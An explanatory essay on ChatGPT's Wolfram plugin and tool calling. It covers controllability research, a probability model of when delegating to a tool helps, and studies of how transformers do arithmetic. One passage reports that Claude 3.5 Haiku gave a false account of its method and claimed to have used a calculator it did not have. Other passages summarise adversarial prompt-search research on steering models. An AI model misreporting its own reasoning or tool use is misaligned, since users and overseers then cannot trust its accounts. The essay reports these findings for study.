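# External Tools and the Controllability of Language Models: The Wolfram Plugin as an Example

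## The Wolfram plugin and how a language model calls a tool

The Wolfram plugin was an add-on that let ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, send calculations and factual questions to software from Wolfram Research. OpenAI launched it on 23 March 2023 alongside plugins from eleven other companies, and shut down the whole plugin system in April 2024. The plugin was an early example of an external tool, a program outside a language model that can run at the model's request and return output for the model to use in its answer. Search engines, calculators and databases can all be external tools, and most consumer chatbots can now connect to some of them.

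In early 2023, ChatGPT wrote fluent English but often got sums wrong. Passing the sums to a program that does them the same way every time looked like a remedy, at least until the models improved. How much control this gives anyone over the system depends on how the model passes the sum to the program.

Stephen Wolfram, founder and chief executive of Wolfram Research, proposed joining the two products early on, and his blog posts are the fullest account of how the plugin worked. However, he sells the product he describes, and he chose the examples, so the posts are a better guide to what the plugin could do than to how often it did so.

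### What the model does and what Wolfram's software does

A language model is a very large neural network. ChatGPT's has a few hundred billion adjustable numbers. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building the reply one token at a time. Because each pick is partly random, the same question can get different answers in two sessions. In his launch post, *ChatGPT Gets Its "Wolfram Superpowers"!*, Wolfram warned readers that they might get different results from his examples, "sometimes better, sometimes worse".

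Training adjusts the network until its continuations resemble text that people have written, and a resemblance can be false. On 9 January 2023 Wolfram (2023), in *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*, showed ChatGPT giving a confident and wrong figure for the distance from Chicago to Tokyo. His explanation was that the network could have reproduced the figure if it had occurred in the training text. Failing that, it could only generalize from the distances between other cities, which doesn't get you there, because the problem needs an actual algorithm. On a sphere of radius R, the shortest route over the surface between two points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, and longitudes that differ by Δλ, has the length

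d = R · arccos(sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ)

With the coordinates of the two cities and an Earth radius of 3,959 miles, this comes to about 6,300 miles, which anyone can quickly check with a pocket calculator.

In the same post, ChatGPT failed to compute 3 to the power 73 (a 35-digit number), the circumference of an ellipse and a textbook integral. It failed in a different way when asked for the largest countries in Central America, putting them in the wrong order even though its training seemed to have included the correct areas.

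Wolfram|Alpha, which Wolfram wanted to connect, is a question-answering service that his company opened in 2009. It translates questions in ordinary English into Wolfram Language, the company's programming language. Wolfram Language includes many facts as well as mathematical functions, so a program can refer directly to a city or a chemical and look up its coordinates or melting point. Company staff curate the data with help from outside experts. The software that evaluates the translated expression is mostly conventional, and the same expression gives the same result every time.

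Wolfram can give more than one answer to the same question. One reader of the January post noticed that it contained two Wolfram figures for the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, 6,313 and 6,296.06 miles. The most likely reason is that the two calculations used different reference points within the cities or different shapes for the Earth. Either figure is accurate enough for a traveler, but a computed answer is exact only under the assumptions somebody has made, and the person who asked may never see them.

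### A tool call, step by step

A tool call automates the copying and pasting that Wolfram did by hand in January to correct ChatGPT's answers. He put a question to Wolfram|Alpha, then pasted the result into ChatGPT under the same question. ChatGPT replied with a polite correction and gave the right answer when he asked again. When a reply about livestock in Turkey contained invented numbers, he had ChatGPT list the facts worth checking, ran them through Wolfram|Alpha, and gave ChatGPT the results for a second draft.

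OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) says that, out of the box, "the only thing language models can do" is emit text, and that another process is needed to follow any instructions in it. Developers therefore settle on a fixed format for tool requests and run the model inside a second program that looks for them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models after the first, general phase, calls this program the orchestrator. With the plugin switched on, answering the Tokyo question takes five steps.

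1. **ChatGPT's software adds a description of the tool to the model's context.** The context is all the text that the network processes before it produces the next token. Here it includes the name of the Wolfram plugin, what the plugin is good for and how to phrase a request. The user's question follows.
2. **The model writes a call.** Given that description and its training, a likely continuation of "How far is it from Tokyo to Chicago?" is no longer a number. It is a request to the plugin, something like `{"input": "distance from Tokyo to Chicago"}`.
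3. **The tool runs.** The orchestrator recognizes the format, halts the model and sends the query to Wolfram's servers. Wolfram|Alpha turns it into Wolfram Language, looks up the coordinates and computes the distance. The language model takes no part in this.
4. **The result comes back as text.** The orchestrator appends it to the conversation. In the format that Wolfram Research now offers for the purpose, the text opens with the query as received and any assumption made about its meaning. For "properties of diamond", the assumption is that diamond means the mineral, and the text explains how to ask for another sense of the word.
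5. **The model writes its answer.** Generation resumes with the figure now in the context, and the figure ends up in an ordinary English sentence. Wolfram got the correct distance this time, and a follow-up request produced a map of the route.

The steps can repeat. In Lambert's sample code, the orchestrator checks each output from the model for tool calls. If it finds any, it runs them, appends the results and starts the model again on the longer conversation. Otherwise, the output goes to the user. One question may need several calls. When Wolfram asked ChatGPT to compare the current temperatures in Timbuktu and New York, it called the plugin once for each place.

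The network receives all this as one long text, part of which another program has inserted. Developers train models on examples to produce a call at the right moment, fill in the arguments correctly and use the result. Lambert explains that they usually leave the tool's output out of the training target, so that the model learns to write requests but not to predict the replies. Wolfram's software supplies the distance, but the same sampling process that produces the rest of the model's text still determines whether the model makes a call, how it words the query and how it uses the number in its final sentence.

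On the same day, OpenAI introduced a second kind of tool, the code interpreter, which is an isolated environment that runs Python programs written by the model. Each conversation had its own session, which kept its contents between calls and had some temporary disk space but no internet access. The loop is the same, except that the request is a program and the result is whatever the program prints. Asked for the 50th Fibonacci number, the model can write a six-line function and get back 12586269025. Python could evaluate the distance formula as well as Wolfram|Alpha can, but without internet access, the model would have had to provide the coordinates of Tokyo and Chicago. Wolfram|Alpha supplies the data as well as doing the arithmetic.

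### The parts of the plugin

In 2023, a company that wanted to offer a plugin needed a web API (an internet address where its software accepts requests from other programs), a specification of that API in a standard format called OpenAPI, and a short file called the manifest. The manifest gave the plugin one name and description for people and another for the model. It also held a link to the specification and some contact and login details. Users chose which plugins to switch on at the start of a conversation, and ChatGPT's software then put the documentation for those plugins into the context.

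OpenAI's sample manifest, for an imaginary to-do list, describes the app to the model in one short phrase. Wolfram's description was several hundred words long. A copy survives on a third-party site under the title *Wolfram ChatGPT Plugin*, and most of it is advice on phrasing. The model should send multi-step problems to Wolfram|Alpha one equation at a time, with single-letter variables. It may keep units like kilograms in the arithmetic but must remove words like "books" and "dogs". It should turn a question about how long it takes to pay off a credit card into "credit card balance $9000, apr %23, $300/month". It should also translate questions in other languages into English first, and always tell the user when information did not come from Wolfram. A few rules are in capital letters, but the model did not always follow them.

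The manifest's advice is all in plain English. Wolfram's servers could reject a malformed request, but the manifest itself could not enforce anything, and its advice worked to the extent that it shifted the model's output. In Wolfram's *Q&A from April 17, 2023*, a user asked which side makes the call. Wolfram answered that the manifest describes what the plugin can answer and how to ask, and that ChatGPT decides when to call based on that description.

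A call could go to either of two entry points. The first, getWolframAlphaResults, took a query in natural language. It was the easier one for ChatGPT, because Wolfram|Alpha copes with loosely worded input, and the manifest made it the default. The second, getWolframCloudResults, took a program in Wolfram Language and ran it. It could do far more, including simulations, image processing and custom charts, but only if the code was exactly right. (An earlier or parallel version existed as well: a manifest on Wolfram|Alpha's own site covers the natural-language route alone and refers the model to a separate plugin for code.)

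ChatGPT sometimes used both entry points for one request. Wolfram asked for the world's top beef producers, then for a map of them, then for a different map projection. The finished program worked, but it contained the production figures as bare numbers with no link to the underlying data, because ChatGPT had fetched them through the first entry point and copied them into code for the second. Wolfram called this a slight pity, but was impressed that the sequence worked at all.

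The plugin was designed to allow retries. If a program produced errors, the plugin returned them as text, and ChatGPT could rewrite the code and run it again. ChatGPT could also remove irrelevant words from a query or switch from one entry point to the other, and the manifest included an instruction to rephrase any query that Wolfram|Alpha had misinterpreted. In one of Wolfram's examples, a question about the size of Mercury first returned data on the wrong Mercury, and ChatGPT called the plugin again to correct the mistake. Tools can also handle some errors themselves. Wolfram Research offers an API that runs code for language models, recognizes common coding mistakes, and corrects them or suggests a fix.

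Finally, the user could inspect the exchange. A box labeled "Used Wolfram" appeared above any answer that had involved the plugin, and clicking it showed the query ChatGPT had sent and the text that had come back. Wolfram advised users always to open it. In his example about ocean depth, the plugin returned much more than ChatGPT included in its reply, and only the box showed what was missing. The box also let users distinguish numbers that Wolfram's software had computed from numbers the model had made up. They could repeat the calculation without ChatGPT by pasting the query into the Wolfram|Alpha website. To catch a mistake, though, a user had to open the box and know enough to judge whether the query was the right one.

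### From plugin to Foundation Tool

The plugin lasted about a year. According to a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, users could no longer start conversations with plugins from 19 March 2024, and existing ones would end on 9 April. Wolfram Research already had a successor, the Wolfram GPT, which offered the same two systems as the plugin. It was a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up with particular instructions, files and tools.

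OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs too. Its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for the affected business customers and says the transition will eventually cover every type of account. Users with personal accounts can no longer create new GPTs, though existing ones still run. The replacement for GPTs is also called a plugin. In July 2026, according to the release notes in Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), a Plugin Directory replaced ChatGPT's App Directory. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes the new kind of plugin as a bundle of written instructions and connected apps for a given task, which has little in common with the 2023 format apart from the name.

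A shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), has since replaced that format. In 2023 OpenAI had called its plugin protocol an early attempt and predicted that open standards would follow. Under MCP, a company wraps its tool or data in a server, which lists in a fixed format what it can do and what input it needs. The application that a person uses, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is the host, and a component called the client connects it to one or more servers. As before, a description of the tool goes into the model's context, the model produces a call, and the result goes back into the context. But a tool's maker can now write one server for every application that supports MCP, whereas the 2023 plugin worked only with ChatGPT.

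Wolfram Research now sells its software to the makers and users of language models on this basis. On 23 February 2026, in *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*, Wolfram announced a "Foundation Tool", a general-purpose companion to the general-purpose models known as foundation models. He argues in the post that the models still need one. The Foundation Tool comes in three forms.

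The MCP Service is the plugin's direct successor. Wolfram Research's setup guide covers ChatGPT, Claude and several programming environments. The service's tools are WolframAlpha, WolframLanguageEvaluator and WolframContext, the first two of which continue the plugin's 2023 entry points. The cloud version is free for limited personal use and keeps no memory between requests. Wolfram Research says it receives only the queries the model sends, not the rest of the conversation. A local version, included with the company's desktop products, can keep a session going and work with files on the user's machine.

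The second form, Agent One API, combines a language model with the Foundation Tool, so a developer can use it in an existing application in place of a plain language model. The third form is a set of four component APIs for developers who want to build the connection themselves. One returns coding hints, another returns Wolfram Language code, and two return text from Wolfram|Alpha. Wolfram Research requires a subscription key for Agent One and the component APIs.

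Wolfram calls the method behind all three computation-augmented generation. The name is modeled on retrieval-augmented generation, a common technique in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and puts them into the model's context. OpenAI published a retrieval plugin in 2023 for searching a person's or a company's own files, notes and emails. Retrieval can only return what somebody has already written down. It would probably find the distance from Tokyo to Chicago, since many web pages state it. It would do worse with the distance between two villages that nobody has ever paired, and worse still with the current distance to Jupiter, one of Wolfram's examples at the launch. Computation produces the passage on demand. Wolfram calls the result an "infinite extension" of retrieval, which is a fair description, but it also fits a Python session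 that computes a Fibonacci number and puts it into the context. His company adds the curated data and a front end that accepts English.

One of the component APIs, the Context API, does not follow the loop. It takes the user's question as it stands, generates related Wolfram|Alpha queries and returns the facts as text ready for a prompt. The documentation from Wolfram Research gives the example of how long a cheetah would take to round the bases in baseball, for which the useful facts would be the animal's speed and the length of the base path. A developer can run the API on every question before the model generates any text. The developer then controls whether the lookup happens, although the model still writes the answer.

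## What controllability means, and the argument for delegation

Discussions of tools for language models often confuse control over a system with the correctness of its answers, and both with reliability. For example, a developer who runs Wolfram's Context API on every question ensures that a lookup happens, but the final answer may still be wrong.

Controllability is how far a user or developer can determine what a system does, including which steps it takes and which it may not take. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct. Reliability means giving a correct result every time someone repeats the same task or an equivalent one.

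### Right, obedient and dependable

Suppose a user tells a chatbot to use SI (metric) units and asks how far Tokyo is from Chicago. The reply "about 6,300 miles" is correct but ignores the instruction. The reply "about 9,000 kilometers" follows the instruction but is wrong, since the distance is about 10,100 kilometers. A pocket calculator makes neither mistake, because it is exact and carries out whatever operation the user enters. But it can only do operations it has keys for, and a cheap one can't even take a cosine, so its user has complete control over a very small range of behavior.

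Researchers who test for it often find models giving correct answers that break an instruction. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 420 math problems and added one to three instructions to each, such as to use no commas or to answer in Chinese. They scored correctness and instruction-following separately. One model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, solved 67.62% of the problems but followed all the instructions on only 15.47%, so on at least 52% of them it must have given a correct answer that broke an instruction. The best of the 23 models at following instructions followed all of them on 50.71% of the problems. These were open models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's best systems.

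Instructions can also cover the steps a model takes to reach its answer. *ReasonIF* (2025) tests whether reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, follow instructions about that text, such as which language to use or how long it should be. Every open model tested followed them less than a quarter of the time.

Reliability differs from accuracy, and a single score can't show the difference. Two systems can both be right 90% of the time, but one always fails on the same tenth of the questions while the other fails at random. People can learn which questions to avoid with the first system, but they have to check every answer from the second.

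In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by running each task five times. If a share p of the runs succeeds, the task's consistency score is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so consistency is only part of reliability as defined here. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Over that period accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability rose only a little, and consistency was low for all of them. Many of the models also did worse when the researchers reworded the task, though most handled broken tools well.

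### Reaching an output and getting it on request

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, has a stricter notion of controllability, based on which states a system can reach under some choice of input. A system is controllable if it can reach every state from every starting point. In 2023, two groups of researchers applied this idea to language models.

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, start from the reachable set, which is all the sentences a model can generate from a given beginning. Because the model picks its tokens partly at random, that set can include nearly any string, though most have a negligible probability. They therefore define controllability more strictly. For every meaningful sentence, there must be an input that makes the model almost certain to produce it in a finite number of steps. A sentence counts as meaningful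 if it could be pieced together from text on the internet. They argue from assumptions about training, without measuring controllability, that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in this sense, at least in the meaning of what it writes. They also point out that an attacker could then steer it anywhere.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, made the idea measurable. Let x₀ be text already in the model's context that the person writing the prompt cannot change. An output y belongs to the reachable set R_k(x₀) if some prompt of at most k tokens makes the model produce y. Over a collection of pairs (x₀, y), the model is k-ε controllable if

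P(y is not in R_k(x₀)) ≤ ε

so ε is a ceiling on the share of targets that no short prompt can produce. For x₀ they took snippets of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles, and for y a single token. A search program then looked for a prompt of up to ten tokens which, placed in front of the snippet, would make y the model's top choice. They ran it on three open models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b.

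When y was the token that actually came next in the article, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time on every model. For targets picked evenly from the whole vocabulary, from the most likely token to the least likely, the success rate fell to 46.43% on Falcon-7b. Even so, a prompt of four tokens or fewer could sometimes make one of the least likely tokens the most likely. These success rates are lower bounds, since a working prompt may exist even when the search doesn't find one.

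Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit in the other direction. It concerns one layer of self-attention, the operation through which tokens in the context influence one another. A desired output of that layer is out of reach if

‖Y⊥‖ > k · γ

where Y⊥ is the part of the layer's output that comes from x₀ alone and is perpendicular to the desired output, and γ depends on x₀, the layer's weights and the size of the vectors that stand for the tokens. In other words, if the fixed text pulls too hard in the wrong direction, k tokens of prompt cannot cancel the pull. The right-hand side grows in proportion to k, so a longer prompt can cancel more. A whole model has many such layers with other operations between them, and the theorem doesn't cover the combination.

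Users need ordinary requests to produce what they ask for, which is a much stronger property than the existence of some prompt that works. The search program knew the target in advance and tried many prompts until one worked, and those prompts didn't have to look like requests. Someone who wants the distance from Tokyo to Chicago can't search for the prompt that yields "10,100 kilometers" without already knowing the figure.

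Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger property in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*. They asked people to get a model to reproduce an output it had just generated, so the model was clearly able to produce it. People did badly at this with both image generators and language models.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts with a stated change in reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary or length. They scored each rewrite by its distance from the request, on scales from 0 to 1. Llama-3.3-70B had a median error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Much of the error came from unrequested changes. For example, when told to make a text harder to read, the model also made it more formal. Yet when the researchers drew four rewrites from a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B,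 and kept the closest, the median error fell to 0.404, lower than any model in the study achieved in one attempt. The small model could produce good rewrites, but it seldom did so on the first try.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) measured both which outputs a model can produce and how closely it follows requests. They asked for stories with a given degree of formality, from 0 to 1, and after each attempt told the model how far off it was. A degree counted as controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90% of conversation openings. None of three small models covered the full range within five turns without examples in the prompt, but two did with five examples, though their replies often overshot the target before reaching it.

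A model that can produce every degree of formality may still not produce the one the user requests. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. On simpler tasks, such as producing an even number or a string of a given length, one of the small models was almost perfect. Control over a model seems to depend heavily on the task, and it improved with model size in these experiments, so larger models would probably do better.

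A calculator has a tiny reachable set, and its user knows which keys produce each result. A language model's reachable set is enormous, but nobody has a list of the prompts that produce each output.

Reachability also leaves out prevention. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, informally describe controllable AI as AI that "reliably exhibits specified acceptable behaviors and consistently avoids undesirable ones". Once a system can take actions in addition to writing text, avoiding undesirable behaviors matters as much as exhibiting acceptable ones, and no result about what some prompt can bring about establishes that the system will avoid them.

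### Four questions, put to the plugin

For a system made of a model and a tool, the definition of controllability comes down to four questions.

1. Can the user fix what the system computes?
2. Can the user fix whether it uses the tool?
3. Can the user check what it did?
4. Can the user limit what it may do?

The Wolfram plugin does unevenly on them, as its own prompt shows. The description that Wolfram Research wrote for the model told it to "NEVER use snake case" for variable names in Wolfram Language code, and always to use camel case. Snake case joins words with underscores, as in total_cost, while camel case writes totalCost. The underscore has its own meaning in Wolfram Language, so total_cost is not a variable name. Stephen Wolfram reported that ChatGPT still got this wrong sometimes. He compared writing such prompts to wrangling animals, because it was hard to know what would produce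 the desired behavior.

So the company that made the tool and wrote its instructions could not fully control what the model sent to it. Users had fewer means of control. They could add standing requests, like "Use SI units", and in Wolfram's words hope that ChatGPT was "still paying attention" later in the conversation. They could also dictate the exact Wolfram Language code to run, but they still relied on the model to copy it. When the model wrote its own code, it sometimes called functions that don't exist, and Wolfram advised users to look out for these and tell it to stop.

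Users could prevent ChatGPT from using the plugin by leaving it switched off, but they could only ask ChatGPT to use it. In one of Wolfram's examples, he pasted in a string of letters from a DNA sequence. ChatGPT correctly guessed what the letters were, but did not call the plugin to analyze them until he typed "Use Wolfram". Such a request required the user to know that the plugin could help.

The plugin's strong point was that people could check its work, because the "Used Wolfram" box contained code short enough for a person to read. When a request about the colors of European flags went wrong, Wolfram ran ChatGPT's program one step at a time in his own software, saw that it lacked a proper list of European countries, and told ChatGPT to supply one. The repaired program ran, but Wolfram noticed a problem that no error message would have shown. A flag can have several dominant colors, so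 the program might still not answer the question he had in mind.

The snake-case rule shows how little anyone could rely on the prompt to set limits. The firm limits lay outside the model, in the plugin, which passed queries only to Wolfram's software, whatever the model wrote. That is usually enough for a calculator, but setting limits is harder when the tool can send money or delete files.

### The argument for delegation

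Delegation means having a program outside the model carry out a calculation, a lookup or an action. The argument for it in early 2023 was about getting correct answers and had five premises.

1. The model computes unreliably by itself.
2. The tool is exact.
3. The model calls the tool when it needs to.
4. The model asks the tool the right question.
5. The model reports the tool's answer faithfully.

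If all five premises hold, the combined system gives right answers where the model alone would not. In his posts, Wolfram argued mainly for the first two, and his examples from January 2023 made them easy to believe. But the last three are also claims about the model, which is unreliable according to the first premise. The argument isn't circular, because recognizing a calculation, wording a query and copying out a number are different skills from doing the calculation. A model trained on text may well be better at them, and the strength of the argument depends on how much better.

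A little probability makes this precise. Let c be the chance that the model calls the tool. Let q be the chance that it then sends a right query, t the chance that the tool returns a right result to a right query, and r the chance that the model reports a right result correctly. Let a be the chance that the model is right unaided. Then

P(right) = c·q·t·r + (1 − c)·a

The first term covers the questions on which the model calls the tool, where three steps must succeed in sequence. The second covers the questions the model answers without the tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a study of models that can zoom in on parts of an image, also splits accuracy into cases with a tool call and cases without one.

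Take a model that is right 60% of the time unaided, calls the tool on 90% of questions and words 90% of its queries correctly. The tool is right 99.9% of the time, and the model passes on 98% of the right results intact. Then

P(right) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.999 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.793 + 0.060 ≈ 0.85

These numbers are made up but plausible, and they show where the errors come from. Adding the tool raises accuracy from 60% to about 85%. The system still gets roughly one question in seven wrong, although the tool fails on only one correct query in a thousand. Making the tool perfect would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, while raising the share of correct queries from 90% to 99% would bring overall accuracy to about 93%. Once a tool is this reliable, improving it further would gain almost nothing, so effort should go into the connection between the tool and the model.

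Rearranging the formula shows when a call is worth making:

P(right) = a + c·(q·t·r − a)

More calls raise accuracy only if q·t·r is greater than a. In the example, q·t·r is about 0.88 and a is 0.6, so the model should call the tool more often. If a better model were right 95% of the time unaided and nothing else changed, calling the tool on 90% of questions would lower its accuracy to about 89%. In practice, a better model would probably also write better queries, so q and r would rise along with a, and we would need to measure which rises faster.

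Tools sometimes make a model's answers worse. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that on one set of math word problems, Llama 3.2 with a calculator solved ten problems it had missed without one, but missed 219 it had solved. Average accuracy can also rise with tools even though the model now misses some questions it had answered correctly. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a set of questions about a geochemistry simulator, GPT-5.2 with tools missed 43.6% of the questions it had answered correctly without them.

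The formula makes two simplifications. First, it uses a single value of a for all questions, but a well-designed model would call the tool on hard questions and answer easy ones itself. We should therefore compare q·t·r with the model's unaided accuracy on the questions where it calls the tool, which may be far below its average accuracy. Second, the formula assumes that an error at any step makes the final answer wrong. A model that detects an absurd result and tries again, as ChatGPT did with the wrong Mercury, will do better than the formula predicts unless q already counts such corrections.

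P(right) also doesn't measure reliability, because two systems that are each right 85% of the time can differ in how consistently they answer the same question. If the errors are random, a system has only about a 0.44 probability of answering a given question correctly five times in a row. If the errors always fall on the same 15% of questions, it will answer the other 85% correctly every time.

Controllability needs a separate argument because the formula doesn't depend on who makes the decisions. The value of c may be 0.9 because the user demanded a calculation or because training happened to produce that habit. Two systems can have the same value for every variable even if one lets the user see and edit the query before it runs and the other hides it. The second is just as accurate but much harder to control. More user control can even lower accuracy, for instance if someone insists on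 using the tool for questions where q·t·r is below a.

Delegation does hand over control of the tool's result completely, since that result no longer depends on the model once the query is fixed. But the instruction to use SI units applies to the sentence the model writes afterward, and an answer of 6,300 miles counts toward P(right) even if the user asked for kilometers.

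## Exact computation inside the network and outside it

The first two premises of the argument for delegation are that the model computes unreliably and the tool computes exactly. The first premise is harder to judge now than in January 2023, because models have improved a great deal and their accuracy depends heavily on how much of their working they write out before answering.

### Why multiplication is hard in a single pass

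A network produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. If a model answers "742 × 89 =" straight away, it has only one pass to compute the first digit of the answer, 66,038.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set out the calculation in a way that shows the difficulty. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that 742 has a₀ = 2, a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 7, and 89 has b₀ = 9 and b₁ = 8. For each column k of the answer,

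s_k = the sum of all products a_i · b_j with i + j = k

c_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) mod 10

r_k = ⌊(s_k + r_{k−1}) / 10⌋

Here c_k is the digit that goes into the answer, r_k is the carry into the next column, and the carry into the first column is zero. For 742 × 89 this gives:

| Column | Products | With carry | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2×9 = 18 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| Tens | 4×9 + 2×8 = 52 | 53 | 3 | 5 |
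| Hundreds | 7×9 + 4×8 = 95 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Thousands | 7×8 = 56 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Ten-thousands | none | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In 742 × 89, the hundreds column comes to exactly 100, including a carry of 5 from the tens column, and the product begins with 660. Lowering the last digit of the first factor by one, to 741, reduces that carry to 4. The hundreds column then comes to 99, and the product is 65,949, so its first three digits have changed. A model writes from left to right, so it has to write those three digits before any of the lower ones.

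The model can get around this by writing out intermediate steps. To multiply 742 by 89, it can write 742 × 9 = 6,678, then 742 × 80 = 59,360, then add the two. Each new token gets its own pass through the network, and each pass can use the results already in the text. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, cites a proof that T intermediate steps let a network of constant depth solve any problem that a logic circuit of size T can solve.

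The steps have to be small enough, though. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained very small networks to write out their working. Switching from guessed partial quotients to digit-by-digit long division and teaching the skills in stages raised accuracy on single-digit division from 4.0% to 86.7%. Accuracy on multiplication never got above 8%. The networks worked out the partial products correctly, but the format then required them to add as many as nine numbers in one step. They scored zero on four-digit numbers, which were longer than any in their training.

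Bai and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to multiply without writing out intermediate steps. They trained a two-layer network on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers, with the digits reversed so that the units came first. When trained on only the questions and answers, it got fewer than 1% of new problems right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. A 12-layer network did no better. Both networks learned the digits near the ends of the answer but never the middle ones, which depend on the most products of individual digits.

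The researchers then trained the two-layer network on examples that included the working, and removed eight more tokens of it at each stage until only the question and answer remained. This time the network got all 1,000 test products right without writing out any working. Adding a training signal that made the network keep track of each column's running total worked almost as well, at 99%. One pass per digit is evidently enough for four-digit numbers, but the network did not learn to do this through ordinary training.

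### What researchers have found inside

Bai and colleagues traced part of the method used by the network that succeeded. The first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at various positions in the text. The second layer collects the products needed for the current column. This resembles long multiplication, but researchers have found stranger methods in larger models.

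Anthropic researchers traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59, and published the result in the Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit is 5. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. In training, the model had learned to add separately from learning to produce explanations like those people write.

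The same researchers asked the model for the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't compute. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the trace suggested that it had guessed. The plugin's "Used Wolfram" box was much better evidence of a calculation than the model's own statement.

Carries are a weak point in addition too. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They found that the model represents the carry into each column as a continuous quantity. This quantity is the total of the column to the right divided by 10, plus the next total divided by 100, and so on. If there are only two columns to the right and they total 19 and 8, the quantity is 1.9 + 0.08 = 1.98. The true carry is the whole-number part, 1. The model's internal value is noisy, and if it drifts above 2, the digit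 comes out one too high. Errors therefore cluster where the quantity is close to a whole number. In many failed sums, the researchers could still read the correct digit from the network's internal state, and they used such readings to correct some of the answers.

Zhang argues that the layers that would have to produce the new values cannot do exact arithmetic and can only approximate it from patterns. Part of his evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o gave flawless instructions for comparing decimals but still answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. This supports a gap between explaining a procedure and carrying it out. But the claim that exact arithmetic is impossible is too strong, at least for numbers of a fixed length, since Bai and colleagues' two-layer network made no mistakes on its test.

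Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, goes further and attributes the difficulty to the layout of the problem. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves only neighboring digits. Wei put the products of binary digits on a grid and trained a network with 321 adjustable numbers to update each cell from the cells around it. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network correctly multiplied every tested pair, up to 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, learned the single steps perfectly on the same grid but failed when they had to repeat them.

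Wei's network rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, which removes small errors before they build up. Qwen3-4B has no such rounding while it estimates a carry. Writing out the working has an effect similar to rounding, because each written digit is a whole number, though it may be the wrong one. These explanations are partial, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic an open problem.

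### How well models multiply without tools

GPT-4, the most capable model in ChatGPT when the plugin launched, could not reliably multiply two four-digit numbers. Newer models can do much more. The most useful measurements show how accuracy changes with problem size.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, published such measurements in April 2026. They tested models on 10,000 multiplications, presented as text, images and, where possible, audio. To compare problems they defined the arithmetic load

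C = (total digits in both numbers) × (non-zero digits in both numbers)

So 742 × 89 has a load of 5 × 5 = 25, while 700 × 80 has only 5 × 2 = 10, since multiplying by zero is easy. The load is a rough stand-in for the number of steps and ignores carries. For each model, the researchers then fitted the curve

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁C))

where β₀ reflects how well the model does on easy problems and β₁, which is negative, how fast its accuracy falls. The table shows the load at which each curve passes 50%, and the accuracy it gives for three sizes of problem with no zeros. The problems were typed as numerals.

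| Model | Load at 50% | 3 × 2 digits (C = 25) | 4 × 4 digits (C = 64) | 5 × 5 digits (C = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 98% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 97% | 21% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 99.9% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 99.5% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 99% | 72% | 8% |

These percentages are approximate because the curves smooth over a lot of variation between problems of the same load, but they show a sharp fall. A user who tried GPT-5.4 on a few problems like 742 × 89 would probably conclude that it could multiply, and would then get wrong answers to nearly every five-digit problem. In the researchers' checks, models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every format, so misreading was not the cause of the errors.

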